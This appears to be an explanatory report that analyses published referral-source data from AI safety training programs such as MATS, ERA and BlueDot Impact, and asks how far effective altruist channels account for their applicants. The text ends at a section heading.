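# How applicants to AI safety fellowships since 2023 say they heard of them, and whether effective altruist channels matter less

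## The programs, the communities and the question they ask applicants

AI safety training programs prepare people for research or policy work on the risks of advanced AI. They range from free online courses to paid fellowships lasting several months, and several of the older ones began in university groups with close links to effective altruism (EA). EA is a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources, and the name also covers its groups, forums, conferences and organizations. In May 2023 MATS, a research fellowship, wrote that its participants generally came from the AI safety and EA communities. If fellows once came mostly through EA, do the programs' application forms show that this has changed?

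Programs usually ask some version of "How did you hear about us?" on their application forms. An applicant's referral source is their answer, as the program recorded it or later categorized it.

Growth makes it harder to say whether EA's role has changed, because its share of applicants can fall while the number who come through it rises. Suppose that 300 of a program's 600 applicants came through EA in one year, and 400 of 1,600 did so three years later. EA's share would have halved, although the number of applicants who came through EA had risen by 100. Some programs have grown on roughly this scale. BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses, reports training 900 people in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024.

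### What the programs offer

Introductory courses admit the most people. BlueDot Impact's online courses were long called AI Safety Fundamentals, and before that AGI Safety Fundamentals (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of the mental work people do). For the round that began in February 2023, BlueDot's *Applications open for AGI Safety Fundamentals* described eight weeks of reading and online group discussion, then a four-week project, at about four hours a week so that people could keep their jobs or studies. According to BlueDot's *About us*, more than 10,000 people have now taken its courses, which also cover AI governance and biosecurity. These courses are not fellowships, but many people take one before applying for a fellowship, so BlueDot is both a program with its own applicants and a channel to other programs.

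ARENA is a bootcamp that teaches the machine learning engineering skills needed for technical safety research. Participants build a small language model, study its internal workings, train agents by reinforcement learning and write tests of model behavior. The eighth round ran for five weeks in London in May and June 2026, and ARENA reported 571 applications for an initial intake of 27. The organizers look for people who can already code well and have some engagement with AI safety, and they do not consider the program entry-level.

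In a mentored research fellowship, an early-career researcher works on a project with guidance from someone more experienced. MATS, formerly SERI MATS, places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort. The mentors for the winter 2027 cohort come from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and various nonprofits. Each fellow receives a $19,200 stipend, free housing and $24,000 worth of computing. MATS says it selects about 4–7% of applicants, so its fellows are a small and unusual part of its applicant pool.

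ERA runs a similar fellowship in Cambridge, England, where each fellow does an independent research project with a research manager and an outside expert. Its earlier rounds also covered subjects other than AI. ERA's *Hiring Retrospective* (2023) counted 631 applications that year, of which 294 were for AI projects; most of the rest concerned climate change, biosecurity or nuclear risk. ERA dropped the other subjects in 2024, so a comparison of its early and recent applicants includes people who applied to study different things.

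The Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR) is a part-time, remote program for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. In spring 2026 it offered more than 130 three-month projects, most of them taking 5 to 20 hours a week. It accepts undergraduates and does not require research experience, so it comes earlier than MATS in many careers.

AI companies also run fellowships. Anthropic, maker of the Claude models, has had more than 200 fellows since early 2025. Fellows spend four months working on a safety question with a mentor from the company, and over 35% of past fellows then joined Anthropic full time. The company invites applications from physicists, mathematicians and security specialists with no background in machine learning. This could plausibly attract people who have had no contact with AI safety groups, but the recruitment notice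 alone doesn't establish that it does.

### How EA was connected with the early programs

Besides EA itself, applicants repeatedly name LessWrong and 80,000 Hours. LessWrong is an online forum about reasoning and decision-making where much of the early discussion of AI risk took place. Its users include many people in EA and many outside it. 80,000 Hours is a careers organization with EA origins that runs a website, a podcast, a job board and one-to-one advising.

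BlueDot has the most direct connection to EA. In the summer of 2021 a local group, EA Cambridge, ran an online seminar on AGI safety with 168 participants. EA Cambridge called itself "an EA meta org", meaning an organization that builds up the movement instead of working directly on a single problem. It took the seminar's format from an existing introductory program about EA and sent the application forms to AI safety mailing lists and to the mailing list and chat workspace of EA groups. The same team later founded BlueDot Impact, which in late 2022 still described itself as having spun out of Cambridge Effective Altruism. The short history now on BlueDot's website starts with reading groups at the University of Cambridge and doesn't mention EA, but this is only evidence of how BlueDot presents itself and shouldn't be used to draw conclusions about applicants.

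MATS then recruited from the Cambridge course. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) started MATS as a trial in late 2021. It asked the course's discussion leaders to suggest promising participants, interviewed them, and paid those it chose for a six-week trial of ten hours a week. The participants' essays appeared on LessWrong and its technical sister site, the Alignment Forum. Ryan Kidd, who took part in the pilot and later led the expansion of MATS, recalled in The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* (2026) that the pilot had no open applications and that about five people went on to its first research phase. Asking these people how they had heard of MATS would have revealed little, because they had all come from a course that an EA group ran.

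ERA began within a university project, the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative, and separated from it in December 2022. Its funding shows a link with EA. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, recommended a grant of about $820,000 in January 2023, and Good Ventures' *Existential Risk Alliance* lists the grant under the focus area "growing and empowering the EA community".

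There is good reason, then, to think that EA was important to how these programs began and whom they first reached. It is harder to tell how many of the early fellows came through EA, because MATS's 2023 remark mentions the AI safety and EA communities together, and a person could belong to either or both.

### One applicant and four possible answers

Hanna is an invented applicant. In 2023, as a physics student, she hears an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast about AI risk. That autumn she joins an AI safety group at her university. Someone there mentions the BlueDot course, which she takes in the spring, and by the last week she has decided to do research. A year later, a friend from the student group, who also helps run the local EA group, tells her she should apply for a research fellowship she has never heard of. On the application form, under "How did you hear about us?", Hanna types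 "a friend".

Her answer is true, but it leaves out nearly everything someone interested in EA's influence would want to know. She could have recorded at least four things.

One is her first contact with AI safety as a subject. Writing about the 2021 course, EA Cambridge listed popular books, EA, LessWrong, friends, YouTube videos and stray blogs as ways people find the field, and the more recent *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines* adds podcasts, documentaries and social media. Somebody in mid-career may have first come across the subject ten years ago and may not remember it well.

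The last prompt before applying is whatever led the applicant to open the form. Applicants usually remember it clearly, but it may be trivial, such as a reminder email about a deadline.

The most influential prompt is the one without which Hanna would not have applied. Unlike the other items, this is a judgment about cause and effect that only she can make, and she might well judge differently in five years.

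Prior ties include any involvement with EA, LessWrong or AI safety before the application, whether or not it led to the application. A person can have several, and they accumulate as people move from program to program. Kidd advises would-be MATS applicants to take a BlueDot course and says it helps to apply to other programs, including ERA, SPAR and ARENA. Someone who followed this advice would come to MATS with several ties to the field, some of them only months old.

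| What the answer could record | Hanna's answer | Would a reader see EA in it? |
|---|---|---|
| First contact with the field | The 80,000 Hours podcast | Yes, if organizations with EA origins count |
| Last prompt before applying | A friend | No, although the friend helps to run an EA group |
| Most influential prompt | The BlueDot course | Only a reader who knows the course's history |
| Prior ties | A student group and a course | Not from the names alone |

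Read literally, the question on the form is about the program, not the field. Hanna learned of the fellowship and was prompted to apply in the same conversation, so for her the literal answer is also the last prompt. Another applicant might have known of the fellowship for years before applying. Letting applicants tick several boxes would capture more of the ways they heard of it, but the answers wouldn't show which was the first contact and which was the last prompt.

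The same ambiguity can create an apparent trend even when applicants' relation to EA has not changed. Imagine 100 applicants in each of two years, all with exactly Hanna's history. In the first year, 60 name the podcast and 40 name the friend. In the second, perhaps because someone has moved the question to a different page of the form, 20 name the podcast and 80 name the friend. An analyst who counts 80,000 Hours as an EA source would report that the share of applicants coming from EA sources fell from 60% to 20%.

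Applicants' answers can also suggest ties to EA that they didn't have. A software engineer with no interest in the movement may find ARENA on the 80,000 Hours job board and name the board on the form. It is debatable whether that should count as an EA referral, but the answer doesn't show that the engineer had any prior tie to EA. The EA Survey, a recurring survey of people in the movement, has had a related problem with its question about where respondents first heard of EA. Some named a personal contact and then explained that the contact had pointed them to 80,000 Hours, which was a separate category. The analysts advise treating the categories as what respondents considered their primary source.

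### Why programs ask

Programs mostly want to know where to direct their outreach. Jones (2024), in *What do applicants mean when they say they come from LinkedIn?*, writes that BlueDot asks because the answers help its staff improve outreach and marketing. Many applicants had written only "LinkedIn", which could mean a paid advertisement, an ordinary post or a private message. The staff disagreed about how to count these answers, because different assumptions led to different conclusions about whether the marketing was working, so they wrote to the applicants to ask what they had meant. They did not need to know whether the person who wrote a LinkedIn post was an effective altruist.

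ERA published its referral sources in a review of its hiring. Personal connections and EA sources were the most common. ERA compared the sources of accepted fellows with those of all applicants, which helps an organizer see whether a channel brings in unusually strong or weak candidates.

In its 2023 post, MATS responded to critics who feared that training programs were growing the field too fast and drawing in people who would end up making AI more powerful instead of safer. MATS said it advertised mainly by word of mouth, in AI safety chat groups, on the AGI Safety Fundamentals and 80,000 Hours job boards, and on LessWrong and the EA Forum. It also showed a chart of answers to "How did you hear about us?" from people who had filled in an interest form. Its argument treated a background in EA or AI safety as a point in a participant's favor.

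Data gathered for recruitment can provide only indirect evidence of a movement's influence. When an applicant answers "a friend", a recruiter learns that word of mouth is working and that there is no advertisement to buy more of, which is nearly all a recruiter needs. Someone studying EA learns little from that answer without knowing who the friend is. Recruiters can also change the categories each round to suit the current campaign, but comparing answers over several years requires the categories to stay the same.

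The answers also depend on where a program advertises. ARENA keeps to fairly narrow channels, including the 80,000 Hours job board, AI safety channels and its own mailing list, because it wants applicants who already know something about the field. If many applicants name the job board, that is partly because ARENA posts there. Some programs ask directly about prior ties, but for their own reasons. The form for MATS's summer 2026 cohort had separate questions on earlier AI safety courses, programs and organizations. These were meant to help judge whether applicants were working on AI safety for the right reasons, according to MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* (2026).

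## What programs have published about referral sources

Only ERA, MATS and BlueDot Impact seem to have published any breakdown of how applicants to their AI safety training programs heard of them. MATS published two, making four in total, all from rounds that recruited between early 2023 and late 2024. There appear to be none for 2025 or 2026, either from these three or from SPAR, ARENA, Anthropic's fellowship, GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI, which runs AI policy research fellowships) or the research programs Pivotal, LASR Labs, AI Safety Camp and Astra.

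Only BlueDot gave percentages in writing. ERA and MATS each published a chart in 2023 with a one-sentence summary. MATS's later result is a ranking that its co-director, Ryan Kidd, gave in an online comment.

### Two charts from 2023

ERA accepted applications to its summer 2023 fellowship for 22 days and received 631 from 556 people, some of whom applied in more than one subject. In the sentence accompanying its chart of referral sources, ERA put personal connections and "various EA community sources" first, but did not give either share or say which was larger.

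EA was therefore one of ERA's main sources of applications in 2023, but its share is uncertain. ERA's description would fit whether personal connections and EA each accounted for 25% of applications or 45%.

It is also unclear how far the result holds for AI, because ERA described the sources for all its subjects together, and fewer than half of the applications were for AI projects (167 in governance and 127 in technical safety). If a hypothetical 40% of all applications came through EA, for example, EA could have brought in 50% of the AI applications and 31% of the others, or 30% of the AI applications and 49% of the others.

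ERA's chart may also count some people twice, because ERA described it as showing the sources of applications, and there were 75 more applications than applicants. If 40% of applicants came through EA and they made all the extra applications, EA's share of applications would be 47%.

ERA then looked at the 31 fellows it accepted. The number from each source was close to what it would have been if every source had the same acceptance rate. With so few fellows, only a large difference in acceptance rates would have stood out. At the overall rate of about 5%, a source with 60 applications would be expected to yield three fellows, but one or five wouldn't be surprising.

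MATS published its chart in May 2023, before applications for its summer program had closed. The chart covers 381 answers from the interest form. MATS gave no percentages in the text and wrote only that its participants "generally come from AI safety and EA communities".

The chart covers 381 people who filled in an interest form, while that sentence is about scholars. Given how selective MATS is, most of the 381 probably never became scholars. The chart is evidence about who was interested in MATS in the spring of 2023, and only indirect evidence about who took part. MATS also had a reason to stress these communities, since it was answering its critics. That doesn't make its summary wrong, but "generally" could describe a group in which 60% came from the two communities or one in which 90% did.

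MATS had just begun to advertise more widely. It had posted on Twitter (now X) and got a mention on Rob Miles's YouTube and TikTok channels about AI safety. It expected these efforts to lower average applicant quality somewhat, but had "yet to see a massive influx" from them. It was also doing more to reach AI safety student groups. It still relied on the AI safety community to spread the word to senior researchers, such as postdocs, and doubted that the community was doing this adequately. The 381 answers probably came mostly from people MATS's established channels could already reach.

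### BlueDot's percentages for March 2024

The most detailed figures are for BlueDot's March 2024 AI alignment course. The application form asked where people had heard about the course, and BlueDot's staff sorted the answers into rough categories. Jones (2024), in *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, reports that about 51% of applications and 60% of accepted participants came through a recommendation.

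| Source | Share of applications | Share of accepted participants |
|---|---|---|
| All recommendations | About 51% | 60% |
| Of which: EA community broadly | Not given | 20% |
| Of which: generic referrals | Not given | 20% |
| Of which: 80,000 Hours | Not given | 15% |
| Of which: MATS, GovAI, the Atlas Fellowship, Rational Animations and Rob Miles together | Not given | 5% |
| Organic search | 8% | 8% |
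| Everything else (by subtraction) | About 41% | About 32% |

A generic referral is an answer such as "a friend" or "a colleague", which doesn't show what community the friend or colleague belongs to. Organic search means unpaid results in a search engine. The Atlas Fellowship was a program for talented high school students. Rational Animations makes animated videos for YouTube.

The 20% for EA is the clearest number any program has published on the subject, but it covers only the people BlueDot accepted. EA made up a third of the recommendations among those people, and applying that share to the 51% for all applicants gives a rough estimate of 17%. This assumes that BlueDot accepted people from every kind of recommendation at the same rate, which it did not, so the true figure could be noticeably higher or lower.

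BlueDot used "recommendation" broadly. The 80,000 Hours category includes both people who found the course on that organization's website and people whose career adviser suggested it. Hearing Miles mention the course in a video also counts as a recommendation, as does being urged to take it by a close friend. Jones has separate evidence that recommendations matter. Most participants said in interviews that they had applied because they saw other people recommend the course.

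Jones describes organic search, at 8%, as the largest category after recommendations, so no other category can have exceeded 8%. The remaining 32% of accepted participants must therefore have come from at least four smaller sources, unless many of them gave no usable answer. LessWrong was presumably one of these sources. Jones gives an acceptance rate for applicants who came from it, but not their share of the total. If BlueDot counted LessWrong separately from the EA community, it accounted for at most 8% of applications.

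Of the channels in this list, search has the least obvious link to any community, and it was growing. BlueDot improved its website in early 2024, after a year in which search traffic had hardly changed. The site then appeared in Google results about 16 times as often, and clicks from Google rose by 174%. Jones warns that the improvements may not explain the whole increase, because BlueDot was also running more courses and interest in AI safety was rising generally.

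Applicants who search for a program may first have heard of it through a recommendation. One participant told BlueDot that they had read the curriculum and most of the website, then searched for the organization's name on Google and found a Reddit thread praising the course. They must already have known the name, and could truthfully have listed Google, Reddit or wherever they first came across it as their source.

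Jones doesn't say how many people applied, so readers can't convert the percentages into numbers of people to compare with a later round.

### Kidd's ranking and the argument about student clubs

Kidd's ranking came out of a disagreement about where alignment researchers come from. The LessWrong essay *The Field of AI Alignment: A Postmortem* treated EA student clubs as the main route into alignment work during the previous few years. It described the clubs' members as science and engineering undergraduates of fairly ordinary ability. On this view, EA had influenced what kind of people entered the field as well as how many.

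Kidd's reply, collected in *All of Ryan Kidd's Comments + Replies*, was that this seemed "quite wrong", at least from MATS's perspective. Undergraduates made up only about 20% of scholars in roughly the last four programs, and about half of accepted scholars were working professionals. Kidd then listed the main sources of applicants in the most recent round, from largest to smallest:

1. Personal recommendations
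2. Posts on X
3. AI Safety Fundamentals courses
4. LessWrong
5. 80,000 Hours
6. AI safety student groups

Kidd didn't name the round, but it was most likely MATS 7.0. The reply comes after an exchange about selection tests for that round and before a remark about mentors applying for summer 2025. Kidd had posted the call for applications to MATS 7.0 on September 21, 2024.

Kidd's ranking is good evidence that EA clubs don't send large numbers of students straight to MATS. EA clubs are not among the six sources, and AI safety student groups, the nearest category, come last. The ranking is much weaker evidence about how people enter the field, which was the essay's subject. Someone could join an EA club at 20, take a master's degree, work as a programmer for a few years and then apply to MATS at 27 because a colleague suggested it. That person would count under personal recommendations. Hanna,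 the invented applicant whose friend from a student group also helped to run the local EA group, would too.

The figures on age and education have the same limitation. In an interview with The Cognitive Revolution in January 2026, Kidd put the median age of MATS fellows at 27 and said that about 15% already had a PhD. Most fellows are evidently not undergraduates coming straight from a student club, but they could have belonged to one earlier.

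The AI Safety Fundamentals courses, which are in third place, may be another indirect route from EA. In March 2024, 20% of the people BlueDot accepted for its alignment course had come through the EA community. If the same share held for those who went on to apply to MATS, one in five of the applicants who named the course had originally reached it through EA. That assumption is shaky, because people who apply for a competitive research fellowship may differ from the rest of the class.

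Even without percentages, the ranking sets upper limits on each source's share if MATS counted each applicant under only one source. No source can have a larger share than the one above it, and the shares can't total more than 100%. Student groups, in sixth place, therefore accounted for at most a sixth of applicants, or about 17%. By the same reasoning, 80,000 Hours accounted for at most 20%, LessWrong for at most 25%, and the two together for at most 40%.

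Kidd's order doesn't set a useful lower limit on the shares. It is consistent with shares of 20%, 18%, 16%, 15%, 14% and 12%, which would mean LessWrong and 80,000 Hours together brought in 29% of applicants, but also with 60%, 20%, 8%, 5%, 4% and 3%, which would put their total at only 9%. If MATS let applicants name several sources, the upper limits don't hold either.

The table below brings together the four results.

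| Round | Question | Group counted | Number of answers | Form of publication | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERA, summer 2023 | Wording not given | Applications in all subjects | Not given (631 applications) | Chart and a sentence | Personal connections and EA sources most common |
| MATS, summer 2023 | "How did you hear about us?" | People who filled in an interest form | 381 | Chart and a sentence | Generally AI safety and EA communities |
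| BlueDot alignment course, March 2024 | Where applicants heard about the course | Applications and accepted participants, separately | Not given | Percentages | 51% of applications and 60% of accepted participants by recommendation; EA 20% of those accepted |
| MATS, probably 7.0 (late 2024) | Wording not given | Applicants | Not given | Ranking in a comment | Personal recommendations first, then X posts and AI Safety Fundamentals |

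### Universities, social media and AI companies

If EA channels now bring in a smaller share of applicants, a larger share may come through universities, social media used by machine learning engineers, and recommendations from people at AI companies. The published evidence on all three is fragmentary.

None of the four results lists university courses as a category, so the only direct evidence about universities is that AI safety student groups ranked sixth at MATS. How many people hear of a program through a university depends a good deal on recruiters' decisions. For its June 2024 alignment course, BlueDot Impact contacted university group mailing lists but stopped paying for advertisements aimed at students. Students were much cheaper to reach than professionals, but undergraduates attended less and submitted poorer projects. That choice would have reduced the number of students who named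 an advertisement, whatever was happening at universities.

Student groups may have become more important since Kidd wrote. Kairos, which now runs SPAR, also funds and advises organizers of university AI safety groups. It reports that this program has grown from 15 organizers per semester to more than 100 (Kairos, 2026). More students should therefore hear about fellowships through these groups, although the total number of applicants has grown too.

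The strongest evidence for social media is that X posts came second in Kidd's ranking. By contrast, MATS said in May 2023 that its Twitter post had not brought a flood of applicants, though the two statements come from different stages of recruitment. But X is not specifically a machine learning channel. "X posts" would include posts that circulate among effective altruists as well as those that circulate among engineers at a chip company.

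BlueDot's advertising for its June 2024 course is closer to a test of whether programs can reach machine learning people directly. It advertised on LinkedIn, Twitter, Reddit, Blind (a forum where employees discuss their companies anonymously) and DEV (a site for programmers). On LinkedIn it targeted six audiences, including machine learning professionals, software engineers with some machine learning skills, and machine learning academics. Applicants from LinkedIn were slightly stronger than those from other sources. Advertising on Blind and DEV was expensive and didn't produce good applications. Overall, BlueDot judged that paid advertising had worked much better than in March, so it seems possible to recruit some applicants this way.

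These applicants were not necessarily new to the field, since people who already worked on AI safety told BlueDot Impact that they had seen its advertisements on Twitter and Reddit. An applicant who writes "Twitter" may be an engineer who has never heard of EA or a longtime member of the movement. "LinkedIn" is also ambiguous. In a follow-up survey, BlueDot found that more applicants meant a post by someone else than an advertisement.

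BlueDot also tried to divide the credit when an applicant had come by more than one route. It tagged its links to record which advertisement a person had clicked, and compared this with their answer on the form. If someone had clicked a LinkedIn advertisement but had first heard of the course from a friend, BlueDot credited LinkedIn with 0.7 of an applicant. This is a sensible way to judge an advertising budget, but the totals are not counts of people, so they aren't directly comparable with shares from other programs.

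By January 2026, MATS was also advertising outside the AI safety community. It sponsored The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast for people who build and study AI, and gave listeners a dedicated web address for the summer 2026 program. MATS can presumably see how many people used that address, which would be more reliable than applicants' memory, at least for those who followed the link.

AI companies appear in these records mainly as places where programs look for applicants. BlueDot aimed some of its LinkedIn advertisements at people working at frontier AI companies. A company's reputation may also help persuade someone who has already found a course. One participant in the March 2024 round told BlueDot that the people recommending the course seemed credible, "like from good companies", but this comment was about what made the course attractive, not how the participant had heard of it.

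A recommendation from someone at an AI company would probably count as a personal recommendation or, if it was public, as an X post. For example, if a MATS mentor who works at Anthropic posts about an opening and a former colleague applies, the colleague might answer "X" or "a friend", and neither answer would identify the company. The mentor might also be an effective altruist.

Programs also refer applicants to one another. In 2023 ERA forwarded some of its candidates to MATS, CHERI and the University of Chicago's XLab. MATS and GovAI were among the sources that together accounted for 5% of BlueDot's accepted participants in March 2024, and BlueDot's courses were the third-largest source for MATS. As the number of programs grows, more applicants are likely to name the last program they dealt with, regardless of what first brought them into the field.

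ARENA and SPAR have published how many people apply but not how those applicants heard of them. ARENA received about 350 applications for its fourth round, in 2024, and about 280 for its sixth, in 2025. Its eighth round received 571, about twice as many as the sixth. The increase might mean that ARENA had reached a new audience or that its usual channels had more readers.

SPAR has grown even faster. Kairos reports 6,000 applications for a round in 2026, up from 2,400 six months earlier. It says many people trace their interest in AI safety to recent events, and gives as examples Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model known for its hacking ability, and an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Kairos doesn't say how many applicants mentioned them, but this is still the best published sign that AI news now draws in people who might not have found the subject through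 EA. It concerns their first contact with the field, though, not how they heard of SPAR. Someone who became worried after reading about Claude Mythos might then have found SPAR through a search engine or a friend in an EA group.

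## Which channels count as effective altruist

BlueDot's staff counted 80,000 Hours separately from "the EA community broadly" when they sorted the answers for the March 2024 course. 80,000 Hours brought in 15% of accepted participants and the EA category 20%, so an estimate of how much EA matters depends on whether the two are added together.

A narrow count includes only sources that the applicant or the program named as EA, such as the EA Forum, a local EA group or an EA conference. A wide count also includes organizations and sites that have EA origins or a large EA audience, whether or not they call themselves EA.

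The narrow count doesn't require anyone to judge what an organization really is, so two analysts with the same applicants' answers should get the same number. It can also show change over time. Many of the older AI safety programs had some early connection with EA, so a wide count based on origins comes close to counting the whole field. If nobody in AI safety had any interest in EA by 2035, but newcomers still arrived through courses and forums whose founders once belonged to EA groups, the wide count would still be near 100%.

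The narrow count misses people who pass through several EA institutions without writing "EA" on a form. Hanna, the hypothetical physics student, is one example, because she wrote only "a friend". The wide count would have included her if she had instead named the 80,000 Hours podcast or BlueDot's course. It is the better choice for finding out whether the field still depends on institutions that people in EA built, although it also includes people who only used the 80,000 Hours job board and have no interest in the movement.

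The narrow and wide counts can give very different results for Kidd's ranking of MATS's sources. None of the six sources is EA by name, but four could belong in the wide count: AI Safety Fundamentals courses, LessWrong, 80,000 Hours and AI safety student groups. If the six sources covered all applicants and MATS counted each person once, the narrow count would be 0% and the wide count could be as high as 67%.

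### 80,000 Hours

Whether a channel counts as effective altruist can depend on whether it is judged by its origin, funding, current audience or description of itself. Recent information on all four is available for 80,000 Hours.

80,000 Hours (2025) announced that it had legally separated from Effective Ventures, the parent organization it had shared with several other EA projects. This is weak evidence of a break with the movement, because Effective Ventures was spinning out all its projects, including the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs EA's main conferences and the EA Forum.

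80,000 Hours said the new boards included the Centre's chief operating officer and a senior program associate at Open Philanthropy. Wikipedia's article *80,000 Hours* lists Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy's new name) as the largest funder, with more than $20 million up to 2025. In 2023 a member of the leadership team wrote that 80,000 Hours considered itself part of the EA community, although it could pursue its mission if that community didn't exist. In early 2026 80,000 Hours still described itself as one of the largest drivers of EA's growth. It has concentrated on AI since early 2025, but that doesn't necessarily mean its allegiance to EA has changed.

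The best reason not to count 80,000 Hours as an effective altruist channel is its audience. In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours reports that 59% of respondents to the 2024 EA Survey said it was important in getting them involved in EA. Because the survey covers people in EA, that figure doesn't show what share of the 80,000 Hours audience is in EA. A very large website can supply much of a small movement even if hardly any of its readers join, and the 80,000 Hours site had 6.6 million visits in 2024. The organization also spent $4.8 million on social media advertisements and YouTube sponsorships over about two and a half years. Its first long video on a new channel, about the forecast *AI 2027*, had 5.1 million views by the time of the review, and most of those viewers have presumably never been to an EA event.

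Whether 80,000 Hours counts as an effective altruist channel also depends on which of its services an applicant used. In 2024 its advisers held 1,317 calls, each with someone who had applied to discuss their career with an organization that considers itself part of effective altruism. Its job board had 961,519 clicks on vacancies that year, and a click may take a few seconds. Employers treat the board as a general recruitment tool. 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* describes a survey in which 45 organizations gave usable answers, and about 21% of their top candidates had come from the board. The board's tracked placements include places at MATS. An applicant who writes "80,000 Hours" could have used either service.

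80,000 Hours belongs in the wide count, then, but preferably on a separate line so that readers can take it out again.

### LessWrong

LessWrong grew out of the blog Overcoming Bias and a circle of people interested in rationality. EA did not create it and doesn't seem to be its main source of readers. In a late 2023 census of the site's users, 4% of those who said how they had found LessWrong named an EA site, while 28.5% named *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, fan fiction by the site's founder.

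The overlap in membership is much larger. Of the 542 people who answered a question in the census about whether they considered themselves members of EA, 28% chose "yes", 35% "sorta" and 37% "no". People who complete a long community census are probably more involved than the average reader, so these shares may not apply to occasional readers. The shares may also have changed since then. LessWrong's *Surveys* lists results from a later census, published in March 2025, and another census that opened that December.

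Suppose 100 fellowship applicants name LessWrong and resemble the people who answered in 2023. Of these, 28 consider themselves members of EA, 35 answer "sorta" and 37 say they are not members. The narrow count excludes all 100, and the wide count includes them all. The narrow count has the larger error if the "sorta" group are treated as members, and the wide count does if they are not.

Classifying channels by their funding gives a different result again. In 2023 Open Philanthropy recommended $2.96 million over two years for Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs LessWrong, including $2.59 million for the site and exploratory work on new projects. By December 2025, according to Lightcone, the funder's staff still thought well of its work but could not recommend grants because of political and reputational constraints on the people whose money they distribute. Lightcone now relies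 on private donors. It had also received a grant from the EA Infrastructure Fund but didn't expect another.

Classifying channels by funding would therefore have moved LessWrong out of the EA category at some point between 2023 and 2025, and the share of applicants from EA channels would have fallen even if the site's readers had stayed the same. Money from Coefficient Giving is also a poor marker of EA. The notice *Funding for programs and events on global catastrophic risk, effective altruism* explicitly offers support for building EA, but Coefficient Giving also has an "Abundance & Growth Fund" and a team working on US AI policy.

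Lightcone describes itself as a leader of "the rationality, AI safety, and existential risk communities", a list that leaves out EA. LessWrong belongs in the wide count mainly because of who reads it, rather than because of its origins.

### BlueDot's courses and student groups

BlueDot's courses began in an EA group, but their present audience is mixed. When BlueDot Impact announced its founding on the EA Forum, it mentioned that its team had also run a course on alternative proteins (substitutes for meat and other animal products), a common interest in EA. It wanted more people to work on "some of the world's most pressing problems", which is very close to how 80,000 Hours describes its own purpose. BlueDot did not describe itself as an EA organization in the announcement.

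BlueDot and EA still have ties. In 2026 EA's main website listed BlueDot's Incubator Week, a program for people starting AI safety organizations, among its recommended opportunities. People in EA can therefore still hear about BlueDot there, but the listing doesn't show that most people on BlueDot's courses belong to EA. Only a fifth of those accepted in March 2024 had come through a source BlueDot classed as EA. Including MATS applicants who name an AI Safety Fundamentals course is the weakest of the wide count's inclusions so far. They are counted because of what happened in Cambridge in 2021, possibly before they had heard of AI safety.

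AI safety student groups are harder to classify because their histories differ. One may have split from the university's EA group last year and still share its organizers and mailing list, while another may have been started by three computer science students who had just tried ChatGPT. Funding doesn't distinguish them, since Coefficient Giving offers support to group organizers as well as to EA. MATS's category didn't either, because it was simply AI safety student groups. Classifying these answers properly would require each group's name and some knowledge of its history. Without that, it is fairest to include student groups in the wide count only when they are known to have grown out of EA groups, and otherwise to report them as unknown.

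### Posts on X and unnamed friends

A post on X should stay out of both counts unless the applicant says that it came from an EA account. X has no EA origin, and its users are not an EA audience. For example, a researcher who regularly attends EA conferences might post about a fellowship, and an applicant might see the post only because an engineer at a chip company reposted it. The applicant may never have seen the researcher's name, so counting this as an EA referral would treat the researcher's EA ties as the applicant's. Leaving such posts out does mean that some EA influence will go unrecorded.

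"A friend" should also stay out of both counts, because the answer doesn't show whether the friend was in EA. If a program reports that 20% of its participants came through EA, a reader can easily assume the other 80% came from somewhere else, when some of them heard of it from friends in EA. Unnamed friends therefore need their own line, and the EA share should be given as a range.

| Channel | Best reason to count it as EA | Best reason not to | Narrow count | Wide count |
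|---|---|---|---|---|
| EA Forum, EA groups, EA conferences | EA by name | None | Yes | Yes |
| 80,000 Hours | Origins, leadership and its own description | Very large general audience | No | Yes |
| LessWrong | Many users consider themselves in EA | Separate origins; many users do not | No | Yes |
| BlueDot's courses | Began in an EA group | Most participants came through other sources | No | Yes, on origins alone |
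| AI safety student groups | Some grew out of EA groups | Others did not | No | Only if the group's history is known |
| X post by a researcher with EA ties | The author's ties | Says nothing about the reader | No | No |
| A friend of unknown affiliation | The friend may be in EA | The friend may not be | No | Unknown |

### From a fifth to a majority

BlueDot's figures for March 2024 show how these decisions change the result. Each row below gives a share of accepted participants and includes everyone counted in the row above it.

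| Sources counted as EA | Running total |
|---|---|
| The EA community broadly | 20% |
| Plus 80,000 Hours | 35% |
| Plus MATS, GovAI, the Atlas Fellowship, Rational Animations and Rob Miles | 40% |
| Plus all generic referrals | 60% |

Writers can cite the same paragraph by Jones to say that a fifth of the participants came through EA or that a majority did. A fifth is the narrow count, and "a majority" is right only if every unnamed friend and colleague was in EA, which is very unlikely.

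For "a majority" to be right, more than half of the generic referrals would have to come from people in EA if the starting share is 40%, and more than three quarters if it is 35%. BlueDot has not published anything that would settle this. Half of the recommendations whose source it did identify came from the EA community, but that is a doubtful guide to the rest. People whose friends talked about EA may have been more likely to mention EA, which would have taken them out of the generic group.

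The third row of the table is also questionable because its five sources have little in common. Jones gives some evidence that at least one of them, Rational Animations, has a different audience. BlueDot accepted 63% of applicants who came from LessWrong and 58% of those from 80,000 Hours. Jones suggests that these applicants were more likely to share BlueDot's framing of AI safety work and to have thought about how they could have an impact. The rate for Rational Animations was 15%, about the same as the 14% for LinkedIn advertisements. By this rough measure, applicants who came from the videos were more like those who came from advertisements than those who came from LessWrong. They may have been younger or less experienced, which would also lower the rate, but the difference is a reason not to assume that the whole group is EA. The five sources together make up only 5%, so misclassifying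 them would have little effect.

The wide count could be higher than 60%. It should also include LessWrong, which could add up to 8 points, for a total of 68%, if BlueDot counted it separately from the EA community. With all 8 points, the wide count would be 48% even without the generic referrals from friends, and only slightly more than a tenth of those referrals would have to come from people in EA to make a majority. Some of the people who found the course through a search engine or an advertisement were presumably in EA as well.

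At least 20% of accepted participants came through sources BlueDot classed as EA. Under a broader definition, the share is roughly 35% to 48%, without estimating how many referrals from friends should also count.

### The Long-Term Future Fund's estimate

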